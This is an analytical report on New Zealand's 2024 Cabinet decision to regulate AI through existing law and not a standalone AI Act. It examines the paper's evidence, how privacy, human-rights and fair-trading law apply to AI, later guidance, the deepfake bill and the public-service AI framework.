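# New Zealand's 2024 Cabinet paper "Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence"

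## What the Cabinet committee decided in June 2024, and why

On 26 June 2024 the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee agreed that New Zealand would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through existing law where it could, in preference to a standalone statute such as the European Union's AI Act. Judith Collins, Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology and Minister for Digitising Government, had proposed this approach. The committee also agreed to promote the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, as a key direction for policy, and to encourage government agencies to adopt AI while managing the risks.

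The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) led the drafting of Collins's proposal and published it on 25 July 2024 as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, together with the committee's minute. New Zealand had no AI-specific regulation at the time, and the committee did not create any. It decided that ministers who wanted rules for AI should look first to existing statutes and regulators.

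### How the paper became policy

A Cabinet paper is a minister's written proposal to Cabinet or one of its committees. A Cabinet minute is the official record of what they decided, as the McGuinness Institute, a Wellington think tank, explains in its *List of Climate-Related Cabinet Papers* (2025). The two can differ, as they did here. A minute directs ministers and departments, but it is not law. Only Parliament, or someone it has given that power, can place new duties on firms and citizens. A later Cabinet can also drop a policy by agreeing to a different paper. Collins told the committee that her proposal had no immediate legislative or financial implications. Agencies would have to find the resources for their own AI projects.

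Sources differ on the date. The minute (ECO-24-MIN-0119) dates the committee's decision to 26 June. But according to MBIE's web page for the paper, Cabinet agreed in July, and the law firm Bell Gully also gives July in *NZ's AI strategy*. Another law firm, Dentons, gave 26 June as the publication date in *The Imitation Game* (2024), apparently confusing the meeting date with the release date.

The July date probably has a procedural explanation. Under the Cabinet Manual, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), nobody may act on a committee's decision until the full Cabinet has confirmed it, unless the committee has been given power to make the final decision. Confirmation can follow within days. The *Report of the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee* (2024) shows that ministers confirmed on 4 June a decision the same committee had made in the period to 31 May.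 Cabinet normally meets on Mondays, and the first Monday after 26 June was 1 July. MBIE published no confirming minute, so confirmation on 1 July is an inference, but it would make both dates correct. It would also be consistent with a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, which had asked for a Cabinet paper on AI. On 3 July, *AI for school tutoring, instant medical analysis part of NZ's future* (2024) reported that the request had been refused on the ground that the policy was still under live consideration.

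Much of the structure of Collins's paper was in place before she took office. On 24 July 2023, under the previous Labour government, Cabinet directed MBIE and other agencies to report to ministers by early 2024 on developing a cross-agency AI work programme. The minute, which MBIE released as *Additional Item* (2023), set the programme's scope as the public sector, the wider economy, governance, national security and the international policy environment. Labour's ministers took no position on whether New Zealand needed an AI statute, and Collins's main addition was a position on regulation. The work programme was still unfinished eleven months after Cabinet's direction, so she asked the committee to give her until September 2024 to assemble it.

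### The five domains

Collins grouped her proposals into five domains and placed the regulatory policy under strategy. She wanted the government to declare its support for wider use of AI, and to rely on existing law for two reasons. First, she wrote that New Zealand's privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws are largely principles-based and technology-neutral, meaning they govern conduct or outcomes whatever tool a person uses, and that the government can update them if a gap appears. Second, she argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, rules written for "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" may apply far more broadly than they should and reduce the country's productivity. She listed voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements as quicker ways than a statute to deal with problems that did arise. She gave no worked example of an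 existing law applied to an AI system, so the committee had to rely largely on her word that those laws covered AI.

For public services, the paper relies on the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), who leads digital practice across government agencies. ACC, the state accident insurer, had already tried generative AI on back-office work, and the health sector was exploring what Collins called precision health technologies. The GCDO was to help agencies with trials, skills and purchasing, update its guidance and build an "Assurance Model" for managing risk. Collins warned that a failure in public services could have serious consequences and that public acceptance is "hard to build but easy to lose". Agencies could still make their own decisions about AI, and the committee only "noted" the GCDO's role.

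The firmest deadlines were in the economic domain. Collins had already asked MBIE for risk-management guidance for firms and an AI Roadmap to support private-sector uptake. The committee directed agencies to send MBIE their contributions to a work programme by the end of August 2024, and invited Collins to bring the resulting programme back by September.

Collins wrote that international initiatives on AI were proliferating and that New Zealand needed to reconsider which of them best served its interests. The committee told the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade to lead advice on which to prioritise. Collins hoped New Zealand could be a "fast follower" of norms that larger countries set. The committee decided least about national security. DPMC already ran a programme on emerging, critical and sensitive technologies, and ministers noted that it could coordinate with the rest of the AI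 work.

Only three of the minute's twelve paragraphs begin with "agreed". They cover the approach to regulation, the OECD AI Principles and encouraging AI in government agencies. The other nine are notes, directions or invitations.

### What the OECD AI Principles oblige New Zealand to do

The OECD's member countries adopted the Principles in May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and revised them on 3 May 2024, less than eight weeks before the committee met. Five headings state values for trustworthy AI:

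1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet and help to reduce inequality.
2. Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them: safeguards should include human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have the means to challenge its output.
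4. Robustness, security and safety: humans should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm.
5. Accountability: those who build and run AI systems should answer for them, keep traceable records and manage risk throughout a system's life.

Five more make recommendations to governments:

1. Investing in AI research and development, with attention to its social, legal and ethical side.
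2. Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem of data, computing power and ways to share knowledge.
3. Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI, which includes room for controlled testing.
4. Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation, through training and support for displaced workers.
5. International co-operation for trustworthy AI, including common technical standards.

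An appendix to Collins's paper describes the OECD Principles as "soft law". An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, so courts cannot strike down a New Zealand policy for falling short of the Principles, and citizens cannot sue to enforce them. But a country that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment and is expected to do its best to carry it out, and the OECD reviews progress from time to time.

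The Principles also don't settle the main question of June 2024, because a government can follow them with or without an AI Act. France and Germany belong to the OECD and are subject to the European Union's AI Act, while New Zealand adheres to the same text without such a law. If anything, the Recommendation calls for more work on existing law than the committee ordered. Governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks as these apply to AI, and the preamble acknowledges that some frameworks may need assessment and that new approaches may be necessary. Failing to check whether existing statutes work is therefore harder to reconcile with the Principles than having no AI Act.

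### "Light-touch" and what the committee agreed to

The committee's decision does not use the phrase "light-touch", although the government's approach became known by it. Collins promised a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach to AI regulation" in her executive summary, but her fuller passage on regulation and her formal recommendations describe the approach only as "proportionate and risk-based". The committee adopted the recommended wording unchanged.

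A more important omission is the threshold for new rules. In the body of the paper, Collins wrote that regulatory intervention "should only be considered to unlock innovation or address acute risks". Read strictly, this would rule out regulating harms that are widespread and persistent but not acute. The threshold appears in neither the recommendations nor the minute, which records that the committee agreed to regulate "where needed". A minister could therefore later propose a rule against such a harm without departing from the committee's decision, although the proposal would depart from the paper's reasoning.

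The committee agreed to use existing mechanisms "in preference to developing a standalone AI Act", which leaves an Act possible if those mechanisms fail. Collins told RNZ in July 2024 that the government was "always willing to regulate" if doing so was in the public interest.

Lawyers mostly adopted the language of the executive summary. DLA Piper's blog post *From innovation to implementation* (2024) told businesses that sweeping legislative reform was unlikely. Buddle Findlay, in its *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI*, thought the release was meant to tell firms not to delay investment out of fear of future compliance costs. This reading of the government's intentions was probably right, but it made the policy sound firmer than the minute does.

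In 2024 Collins used "principles-based" to describe the existing privacy, consumer and human rights laws. By the time of the 2025 AI Strategy, Bell Gully reports, the government was using both "light touch" and "principles-based" to describe its AI policy as a whole.

### The survey evidence

Collins argued that New Zealand businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what regulation was coming, and that a clear statement of the government's approach would reassure them. To support her account of the problem, she cited surveys, most of them by companies or industry bodies. The paper should have examined their samples more closely.

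The Cabinet paper reports that over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned that AI might serve malicious purposes, go unregulated or cause unintended harm. The figure comes from InternetNZ's *New Zealand's Internet Insights 2023*, for which Verian surveyed 1,001 adults online in November 2023. Verian put this question to only 701 of them, leaving out people who knew nothing about AI and people who were more excited than concerned about it. Two-thirds of that group is about 46% of the whole sample. A fairer national figure from the same survey is the 52% of all respondents who were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on society.

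Despite the overstatement, public unease about AI is real. RNZ reported an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which two-thirds of New Zealanders said AI made them nervous, against a global average of half. In the Verian results, 72% of the 701 were highly concerned that AI might have no regulation or law governing its development, so a government promise to regulate lightly may not reassure them.

For business uptake, Collins cited the technology company Datacom, whose survey appears in *NZ companies split on AI adoption*. In July 2023 pollsters questioned 200 senior leaders in organisations with at least 100 employees, and 49% had yet to adopt AI. The sample did not include small firms. Collins did not mention that 82% of the same leaders thought the government needed to introduce specific legislation on the use of AI within government or the public sector. That is narrower than a demand for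 an economy-wide AI Act, but it concerns the public sector, where Collins proposed to rely on guidance.

The uptake figure was also out of date by the time MBIE released the Cabinet paper. Datacom had repeated its survey from 15 to 17 July 2024, finishing a week before the release, according to its *AI Attitudes in New Zealand* (2024). *Big jump in AI usage in Kiwi companies* reported that the share using AI had risen from 48% to 66%. Larger firms had taken up AI quickly while the supposed uncertainty remained, which suggests that it did not slow them much.

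Collins offered two figures to show that uncertainty mattered. One was that only 28% of businesses agreed they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications. The figure comes from a survey the data firm Qrious ran in May 2021, well before ChatGPT, for the *State of AI in New Zealand Report*, on which MBIE was a partner. *NZ organisations risk being left behind in Artificial Intelligence plans* (Williams, 2021) describes the respondents as decision-makers and analytics leaders in companies, government and tertiary education, so "businesses" is a loose term. Qrious itself attributed the lag among less advanced organisations to cost, capability and finding the right partners.

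The other figure is that 78% of small businesses were worried that AI was outpacing regulation. It comes from *Four In Five Small Businesses Concerned AI Development And Adoption Is Outpacing Regulation*, which the accounting software company Xero published in August 2023 after surveying more than 3,000 owners in six countries. Xero did not say how many were New Zealanders. Owners with this worry would more naturally want the rules to catch up than want fewer of them.

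None of these four figures measures whether fear of future regulation stopped anyone from using AI. Westpac's list of barriers, which Collins also cited, consists of skills, strategic vision, access to data and cost. Her case is stronger for firms wondering whether a European-style statute is coming, because it is useful for them to know that ministers would rather not write one. But that doesn't help firms that are unsure what the Privacy Act already requires of their chatbots, and the 28% figure is about that kind of uncertainty.

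### The Privacy Commissioner's reservations

Collins's paper summarises comments that Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, made before the committee met. He strongly supported a proactive government approach and agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but he objected to the pace. Organisations were making decisions about AI without clear guidance on managing the risks, and in his view this was driving public concern. He feared that the work programme would take too long to produce a shared national approach, and he wanted a full draft to reach Cabinet earlier. Most of all, he wanted to settle how existing regulatory frameworks apply to AI, because that would show whether they needed strengthening.

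Webster's agreement was therefore conditional, because he thought someone had to check how well the existing laws worked, whereas Collins treated them as guardrails already in place. He was also not generally content with the law as it stood. In a briefing to the Minister of Justice in December 2023, he had called for stronger requirements on automated decision-making, and in April 2024 RNZ reported, in *A 'lack of consequences' for managing personal information poorly* (2024), that he was looking at new rules and possible legislation to cover biometrics and AI. He had also convened a Digital Regulators Forum with MBIE, the Department of Internal Affairs, Stats NZ and the Commerce Commission, whose members had agreed to explore guidance for businesses on how existing regulations apply to AI.

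The committee responded in the only paragraph of the minute that has no counterpart in Collins's recommendations. Ministers noted the Commissioner's concerns and recorded that, within the work programme, agencies "may consider" how the current rules apply to AI. They did not instruct any agency to carry out the review that Webster thought urgent, and the September deadline stayed the same.

### The Treaty of Waitangi and the missing impact analysis

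Collins wrote four sentences about the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown that still shapes the government's duties to Māori. She accepted that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations from the development and use of AI, but didn't say what they might be. She described a recent meeting with the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which works on data issues for iwi (tribes), and said she was pleased at how readily its members had taken up AI. She wrote that there seemed to be common acceptance that the danger for Māori was missing out on the better services AI could bring.

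Exclusion is a real risk, but one meeting is weak evidence for a claim about what Māori in general accept. The passage does not discuss Māori data sovereignty, the view that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. None of the recommendations concerns the Treaty, and Collins left consultation with iwi and Māori to individual agencies "as relevant for their activities".

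Collins wrote in one sentence that the proposal did not require a regulatory impact statement, which is an agency's published assessment of a problem, the options for solving it, and their costs and benefits. Under the 2020 DPMC circular then in force, agencies had to supply one for any proposal that would ultimately require a change to legislation. Collins was proposing no such change, so on a literal reading she was right. The circular also required a statement for "in principle" decisions that narrow the regulatory options, as a stated preference against an AI Act does. But that clause elaborates on the rule for proposals that will lead to legislation, which this one was meant to avoid.

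This leaves a gap in the rule, because ministers must publicly compare the alternatives only when they want to legislate. The circular recommends impact analysis for every kind of policy, even when an agency doesn't have to publish a statement. Collins gave her colleagues reasons for relying on existing law, but no estimate of what that would cost or save compared with an AI Act, and no assessment of where existing statutes might fall short.

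## How existing law is meant to cover AI

Collins argued against a standalone AI Act because existing laws were technology-neutral and Parliament could amend them, rules for "speculated harms" risked reaching too far, and tools such as guidance and audits were faster. Under technology-neutral laws, a firm that misleads a customer with AI breaks the same law as one that misleads her by letter. Rules for AI could reach too far because people use the same technology to tidy up emails and to decide who gets a mortgage.

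The minister's argument that existing law can cover AI is sensible for familiar wrongs that people commit with new tools. It is weaker on how gaps would be closed. Amending a statute depends on someone finding the gap and on ministers giving the amendment parliamentary time. Firms can ignore voluntary guidance and any audit requirement that has no basis in law. The point about speculated harms doesn't apply to harms people are already suffering.

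### What the four main Acts do

The Privacy Act 2020 covers information about identifiable people, and its thirteen privacy principles bind almost every organisation. An organisation may collect only the personal information it needs for a lawful purpose. It must take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate before using it, and may generally use it only for the purpose it was collected for. It must also take reasonable security precautions and report serious breaches, as the law firm Wynn Williams explains in *Navigating AI, security and cyber washing for New Zealand businesses*. People can ask to see and correct what an organisation holds about them. In a submission to Parliament on deepfakes, the Privacy Commissioner (2026) reasoned from this right of correction that false information about a person is also personal information. On that reasoning, the Act covers false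 information that an AI tool invents about a customer.

The Human Rights Act 1993 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability, age and employment status, in areas that include jobs, housing and access to credit. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason. The Act is well suited to AI because nobody has to prove intention. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group by using postcodes or spending patterns, even if its developers gave it no data on ethnicity.

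The Commerce Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, enforces the Fair Trading Act 1986 and the Commerce Act 1986. On 18 November 2026 it published guidance on how both apply to AI. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand warns businesses AI won't shift legal risk*, quotes the Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan: "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility." The guidance creates no new law, and the Commission says it does not regulate AI tools themselves.

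The Fair Trading Act prohibits misleading conduct in trade (section 9) and particular kinds of false claim, including invented endorsements (section 13). According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the Commission warned firms about misleading chatbot answers, AI-written product claims they cannot back up and reviews not based on a real customer's experience. It also warned against "AI washing", or overstating how much AI a product uses. A business can face a penalty of up to $600,000 for each breach. In August 2026 the District Court ordered Brand Developers, which trades as The TV Shop, to pay $1.104 million for conduct that included staff posting reviews without disclosing their link to the company. The Act also covers job offers. Strydom (2026) notes in *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* that a firm could breach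 it if its AI tool drafts an advertisement promising flexible hours that the job doesn't have.

The Commerce Act prohibits cartels (section 30), misuse of substantial market power (section 36) and anti-competitive acquisitions (section 47). The New Zealand Commerce Commission's *Navigating the rise of AI*, a paper based on a July 2025 webinar, applied each prohibition to AI. Competitors who agree to use a pricing algorithm that produces cartel conduct are liable in the usual way. A firm can gain market power by accumulating data. Hiring away a start-up's experts may count as acquiring the start-up.

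The Commission was less sure about a firm that does not know its algorithm is coordinating prices with rivals. It thought the firm's liability "arguable", on the theory that the algorithm acts as the firm's agent under section 90. The November 2026 guidance is blunter, and News Wire quotes the line "Automating the behaviour does not make it lawful", but that line does not settle whether a firm that didn't know is liable.

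Guidance is a regulator's opinion of the law, and courts can disagree with it. The AI cases in the Commission's 2025 paper came from overseas. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and US authorities acted against a review-writing service and against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. The wording of the four Acts supports Collins's claim of technological neutrality, but the TV Shop case was about employees, and the Commission cited no New Zealand judgment applying either of its Acts to AI.

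### A lender with a screening tool and a chatbot

Suppose a lender buys an AI tool that scores loan applicants using their bank records, address and data bought from other companies. The lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off, and sends people who complain to a chatbot. A refused applicant might have three different grievances.

Her first complaint might be that her personal data was misused. Perhaps the tool counted a debt she repaid years ago, or the lender gave its customers' records to the tool's maker to train the next version. The Privacy Act applies. She can ask the lender for the information it holds about her, including her score, although it may withhold trade secrets. She can also ask it to correct mistakes. If that fails, she can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who investigates and tries to settle disputes. She can then go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which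 can award damages. In most cases she must show that the lender breached a privacy principle and that the breach caused her harm, such as financial loss or significant humiliation.

Her remedies are limited because the Act has no civil penalties for a breach of this kind and gives her no right to have her data erased. In the 2026 submission, the Privacy Commissioner noted that successive commissioners have advocated adding both.

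She might also suspect discrimination if the tool gives applicants from certain suburbs lower scores and the lender therefore refuses Māori applicants more often than others with similar finances. This could be indirect discrimination under the Human Rights Act. The Human Rights Commission would offer mediation, and the same tribunal would decide the case if mediation failed. She would have to show that using the tool had the effect of treating people differently on a prohibited ground. The lender would then have to establish a good reason, for example that an applicant's suburb does predict default.

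She would have trouble getting evidence, because the pattern is in the lender's records of other applicants and her right of access covers only her own information. The lender may not know about the pattern either, because the Act doesn't require it to look for one.

Her complaint about the chatbot is the easiest part of her case. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that late fees stop while a complaint is open, the lender has probably breached the Fair Trading Act. The Commerce Commission can act on this, and the Financial Markets Authority enforces a similar ban on misleading conduct in financial services. She can also bring a claim herself, and a screenshot may provide most of the evidence she needs. She must show that the statement was misleading or likely to mislead and, if she wants compensation, that she lost money because of it. She does not have to show that anyone at the lender knew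 what the chatbot had told her.

The Commerce Act would matter if rival lenders used the same tool to set interest rates. The Commission warns in its guidance that using an independent software supplier does not automatically protect a business. It suggests that businesses ask, before signing up, whether competitors' information feeds into the tool's recommendations and whether the supplier keeps each client's data separate. Borrowers who paid too much would be unlikely to discover any of this, so enforcement would depend mainly on the Commission.

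### What the law does not require beforehand

No general New Zealand law requires the lender to test the tool for bias before using it, commission an audit, register the tool, or have a person review refusals. The lender also does not always have to tell applicants that software scored them, though the Commission advises firms to consider disclosing their use of AI where silence could mislead. Consumer credit law requires a lender to make reasonable inquiries into whether a borrower can afford a loan, but that duty applies whether or not the lender uses AI.

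A private lender can automate its decisions without explicit legislation, but public agencies have less freedom. According to *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, they need explicit legislation before they automate statutory decisions, and their staff must keep records of how AI affected the agency's affairs.

In the *Q&As* from its webinar, the New Zealand Commerce Commission answered a question about whether existing law was fit for purpose or whether New Zealand should want an AI Act like the European Union's. It said its laws could tackle "many" of the competition and consumer harms people had identified. But it added that both of its Acts deal with conduct after it has occurred, while newer AI and digital laws tend to set rules beforehand for designated activities. It also pointed to a possible Australian ban on unfair trading practices, which would cover conduct between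 misleading and unconscionable, such as subscription traps. The Commission thought such a ban would probably be useful, which suggests it saw at least some room for improvement.

An Act on the European model would change the lender's position considerably. The EU's Act bans some uses of AI and sets heavier duties for those it classes as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Before selling the screening tool, its maker would have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool met the Act's requirements. The lender would have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, assign competent staff to oversee it and tell applicants that it was being used. A refused applicant could ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The chatbot would have to make clear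 that it was not human.

These duties would help most with discrimination, because someone would have to check for bias before any applicant was refused. They would add little on false statements, which New Zealand law already covers well. They would also impose costs on lenders whose tools harm nobody, which is the kind of overly broad regulation Collins feared. Her objection is only partly fair to the European law, though, because its heaviest duties apply to a limited list of uses. Legislators have to guess which uses belong on any such list.

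### Lensen's objection and the lawyers' replies

Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, responded to the Cabinet paper in a 2024 opinion article in the *New Zealand Herald*. The facts printed with the article compare New Zealand's policy with European bans on uses such as mass scraping of facial images from CCTV footage, and with President Biden's order that large technology firms share the results of their safety tests. They also include the Privacy Commissioner's remark that he can issue only token fines compared with Australia and other countries. Together, these comparisons amount to an objection that existing law neither bans the worst uses in advance nor punishes them severely enough afterwards.

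Collins's paper contains a good answer to the concern that privacy fines are too small. Parliament can raise them in the Privacy Act, and higher fines would also deter firms that misuse data without using AI. But this works only if Parliament does raise them, and in June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner's office was still asking for civil penalties.

The reply to calls for advance bans is that New Zealand can watch larger jurisdictions first. DLA Piper's lawyers took this view on their blog, Technology's Legal Edge, supporting the light-touch approach because the EU's Act was the first of its kind and its influence was still unclear. Waiting has had some value. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so a New Zealand law that copied it would have lost its model within months. But people may be harmed in the meantime, and DLA Piper did not weigh that risk.

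Other firms had more mixed views. Simpson Grierson expected the technology community to welcome the policy and thought it would help promote New Zealand as friendly to innovation. But the firm also thought the policy would do little about public concern that current laws are badly suited to some of AI's novel risks, and it worried about a growing gap with the EU and Australia. The concern about Australia has eased since the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025. Buddle Findlay could not tell how the New Zealand government meant to persuade the public to accept minimal regulation. It slightly overstated the problem by attributing to "the public" a figure that Xero had collected from small-business owners.

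### Rules added or proposed since 2024

The best evidence for Collins's approach is the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, a set of binding rules that the Privacy Commissioner made without a new statute. Biometrics are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face scan, that software can use to recognise people. The Privacy Act already allowed the Commissioner to adapt the Act's principles to particular kinds of information. The Commissioner published a draft of the code in 2024 and issued the final version in 2025. The code took effect on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

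The biometrics code also borrows a requirement from European law that New Zealand's general statutes lack, that organisations assess a technology before using it. Before using biometrics, an organisation must have reason to believe that the technology is effective and proportionate to its purpose, and must adopt safeguards. The code also restricts attempts to infer people's emotions or to sort them by characteristics such as ethnicity. A lender that matched applicants' faces to their identity photographs would have to justify the face-matching in advance, but not the tool that decides whether they get the loan. The code shows that regulators can impose advance duties through existing law, which weakens the claim that such duties need an AI Act. It does not explain why face-matching should need prior assessment when credit scoring does not.

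The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action*, published in May 2026, is guidance for the leaders of regulatory bodies on their own use of AI, and it puts no duties on business. The ministry advises them to start with small trials and keep authorised people in charge of decisions. It warns about "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It also reminds them that members of the public can use the Official Information Act 1982 to ask how they reached a decision that AI influenced.

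The ministry's figures suggest that this advice came early in the public service's use of AI. In the 2025 Public Service Census, 67% of public servants had never used AI for work and 12% used it daily or weekly. Regulators who understand AI should be better at supervising firms that use it, but the guidance doesn't explain how to investigate a firm's AI system. For businesses, the nearest equivalent is MBIE's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence guidance for businesses*, which the law firm Duncan Cotterill describes as voluntary in *New Zealand releases 'Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses'*. The Commerce Commission's guidance is closer to the explanation of existing rules that the Privacy Commissioner asked for in 2024, but it appeared more than two years after he called the matter urgent.

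The clearest gap concerns sexual deepfakes, which are images made or altered with software to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. The existing offences cover making or posting an "intimate visual recording", a term that fits photos and video from a camera better than generated images. Parliament revised this area of law in 2022 without explicitly including deepfakes. Laura McClure, an ACT party MP, proposed extending the definition to images "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* would make this change in the Crimes Act 1961 and the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015.

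The Privacy Commissioner supported the bill and explained that the Privacy Act alone could not deal with intimate deepfakes. That Act's duties generally don't apply to individuals acting in their private lives, who make most intimate deepfakes. It also favours conciliation between the parties, which could harm the victim. The bill might also help victims get images removed. Under the 2015 Act, a website that wants protection from liability must take down a post within 48 hours of a complaint if the person who posted it does not respond, but can leave the post up and keep its protection if that person does.

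McClure called her bill a "simple tweak to existing laws" and said it would neither ban a technology nor create a new regime, according to Scoop's *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*. That is almost exactly the method Collins had recommended. But McClure also said that the online safety organisation Netsafe was receiving complaints every day, so the harm was well established before Parliament voted. Collins's approach relies on ministers to notice when the law falls short, but McClure proposed this change through a member's bill, which an MP introduces in their own name and not on behalf of the government.

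Submitters mostly wanted to improve the amendment. Netsafe (2026) recommended that the new provision apply whether or not the subject knew or consented, to match the existing definition. The New Zealand Law Society objected in its submission, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, that the drafting did not appear to account for satire and political speech. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, argued in *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes* (2026) that Parliament should also ban the apps that make such deepfakes. Her proposal is harder to fit within Collins's approach because it would regulate the tool as well as the conduct.

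The bill passed its first reading in May 2026 with support from several parties. In August, New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) page still listed it as before a select committee, whose report was due on 19 November, twelve days after the general election. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament is dissolved, so unless MPs finished the bill early, even this small amendment now depends on the new Parliament voting to reinstate it.

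## From the Cabinet paper to the public-service framework and the 2025 strategy

Ministers left most of the practical work until after the June 2024 decision. Agencies' contributions to the cross-portfolio work programme were due in August and the programme itself in September. Collins also planned guidance for firms, an AI Roadmap and a review in mid-2025. MBIE published the guidance in July 2025, alongside a national strategy that served roughly the same purpose as the planned roadmap. The work programme and the review are harder to trace.

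### The missing September report

MBIE released the committee's instruction to Collins but does not appear to have published any paper or minute showing that she reported back. The closest evidence is an October 2024 press release, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, in which Collins wrote that MBIE had developed "an initial cross-portfolio which focuses on policy changes". The quotation is missing a noun, presumably "work programme". Collins did not say whether the committee had seen it.

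The programme may never have been finished. On the web page for the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework*, which mentions the July 2025 strategy, the GCDO still describes MBIE as "compiling" the programme. Cabinet's June 2025 minute on the subject cited the June 2024 decision and nothing in between. The strategy probably absorbed whatever agencies had sent in. The mid-2025 review also seems never to have been completed, because the paper that ministers considered that June did not assess how the 2024 approach had worked.

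Collins used the October release mainly to announce that New Zealand was joining the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed the declaration at a British summit in November 2023, agreeing to cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI systems. It imposes no legal duties, and joining required no change in New Zealand, which had already signed a similar text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in May 2024. Some other signatories also set up AI safety institutes to study advanced models. Ali Knott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, argued in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* that New Zealand's lack of an institute kept it out of some important international discussions.

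### The Public Service AI Framework

The public service moved faster than MBIE. Paul James, then the GCDO, launched its framework on 30 January 2025. It covers every form of AI that agencies use, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' announcement, *Public Service AI Framework* (2025). The framework's five principles are the OECD's five values for trustworthy AI, lightly reworded. The law firm Russell McVeagh notes in *Release of public sector AI framework* that the principle on human-centred values covers labour rights and human oversight, and that the accountability principle covers auditing.

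The GCDO recommends that agencies check AI projects against these principles during design and use them to write internal policies, train staff and evaluate results. RNZ (2025) reported that agencies "must" publicly disclose how AI affects outcomes and that public servants have a right to be consulted about changes to their work. Those are principles of the framework, but the GCDO tells agencies that the framework is "not binding". The binding duties come from the laws that the GCDO lists alongside it, including the Privacy Act, the Official Information Act, the Human Rights Act and the Public Records Act.

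The GCDO's page also wrongly presents Collins's threshold for new rules, that they should only unlock innovation or address acute risks, as a decision of ministers. The minute omits this threshold, so a public servant who relied on the page would believe that Cabinet had set a stricter test than it did.

More practical advice followed within days. Scoop reported that on 3 February Collins released guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* replaced an interim version and sits beneath the framework, which "should underpin all AI work in the public service". The guidance distinguishes public tools that anyone can use from enterprise systems whose data and settings an organisation controls. Under the guidance, agencies should assess risks throughout a system's life, tell people how they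 are using it, train their staff and test a prototype before spending much money, and they remain responsible for whatever they deploy.

Three academics, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, thought the framework (PSAIF) and the guidance (RAIG) fitted together badly. Their *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* includes a chapter called *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*. They considered the framework "fit for purpose" as a strategy, but wrote that it does not specify how agencies should carry that strategy out. For example, the GCDO names the Official Information Act as relevant without explaining how much it constrains the use of AI. In The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025), Lensen explained that people can ask for information about a decision an agency such as ACC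 made about them, but that the answer will be worth little if a system that cannot explain its output helped make the decision.

In June 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) appointed an expert panel to advise on responsible AI use in the public service. Michael Witbrock, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, chairs it. *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service* lists the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie and Te Taka Keegan, a co-director of the University of Waikato's AI institute, among the other members. Members serve for up to two years. The GCDO sets the panel's direction and can ask members to review an agency's work, but members cannot approve or stop a project.

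The Assurance Model, the risk-management tool that Collins promised in 2024, has been the slowest item. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) listed it as forthcoming in the February 2025 guidance. *New Zealand unveils AI efficiency program for public service industry* (Alvaro, 2026) reported on a new two-year plan in January 2026, and the GCDO's *Public Service AI work programme to 2027* still includes creating the model. The programme also includes safety certification, a marketplace for AI products and a search assistant for the Govt.nz website. Agencies have not waited for the model, and 70 government organisations reported 272 use cases for AI in one survey (GCDO, *GCDO role*).

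### Reti's strategy and the June 2025 decision

Shane Reti took over the science, innovation and technology portfolio from Collins in January 2025, but Collins kept responsibility for AI in the public service. She had promised in October that the government would consult the public on a national strategy. Reti instead told MBIE to consult selected universities, research institutes, companies and industry bodies in April. They broadly agreed that New Zealand needed a strategy, but many wanted the government to do more, including investing in national capability and infrastructure.

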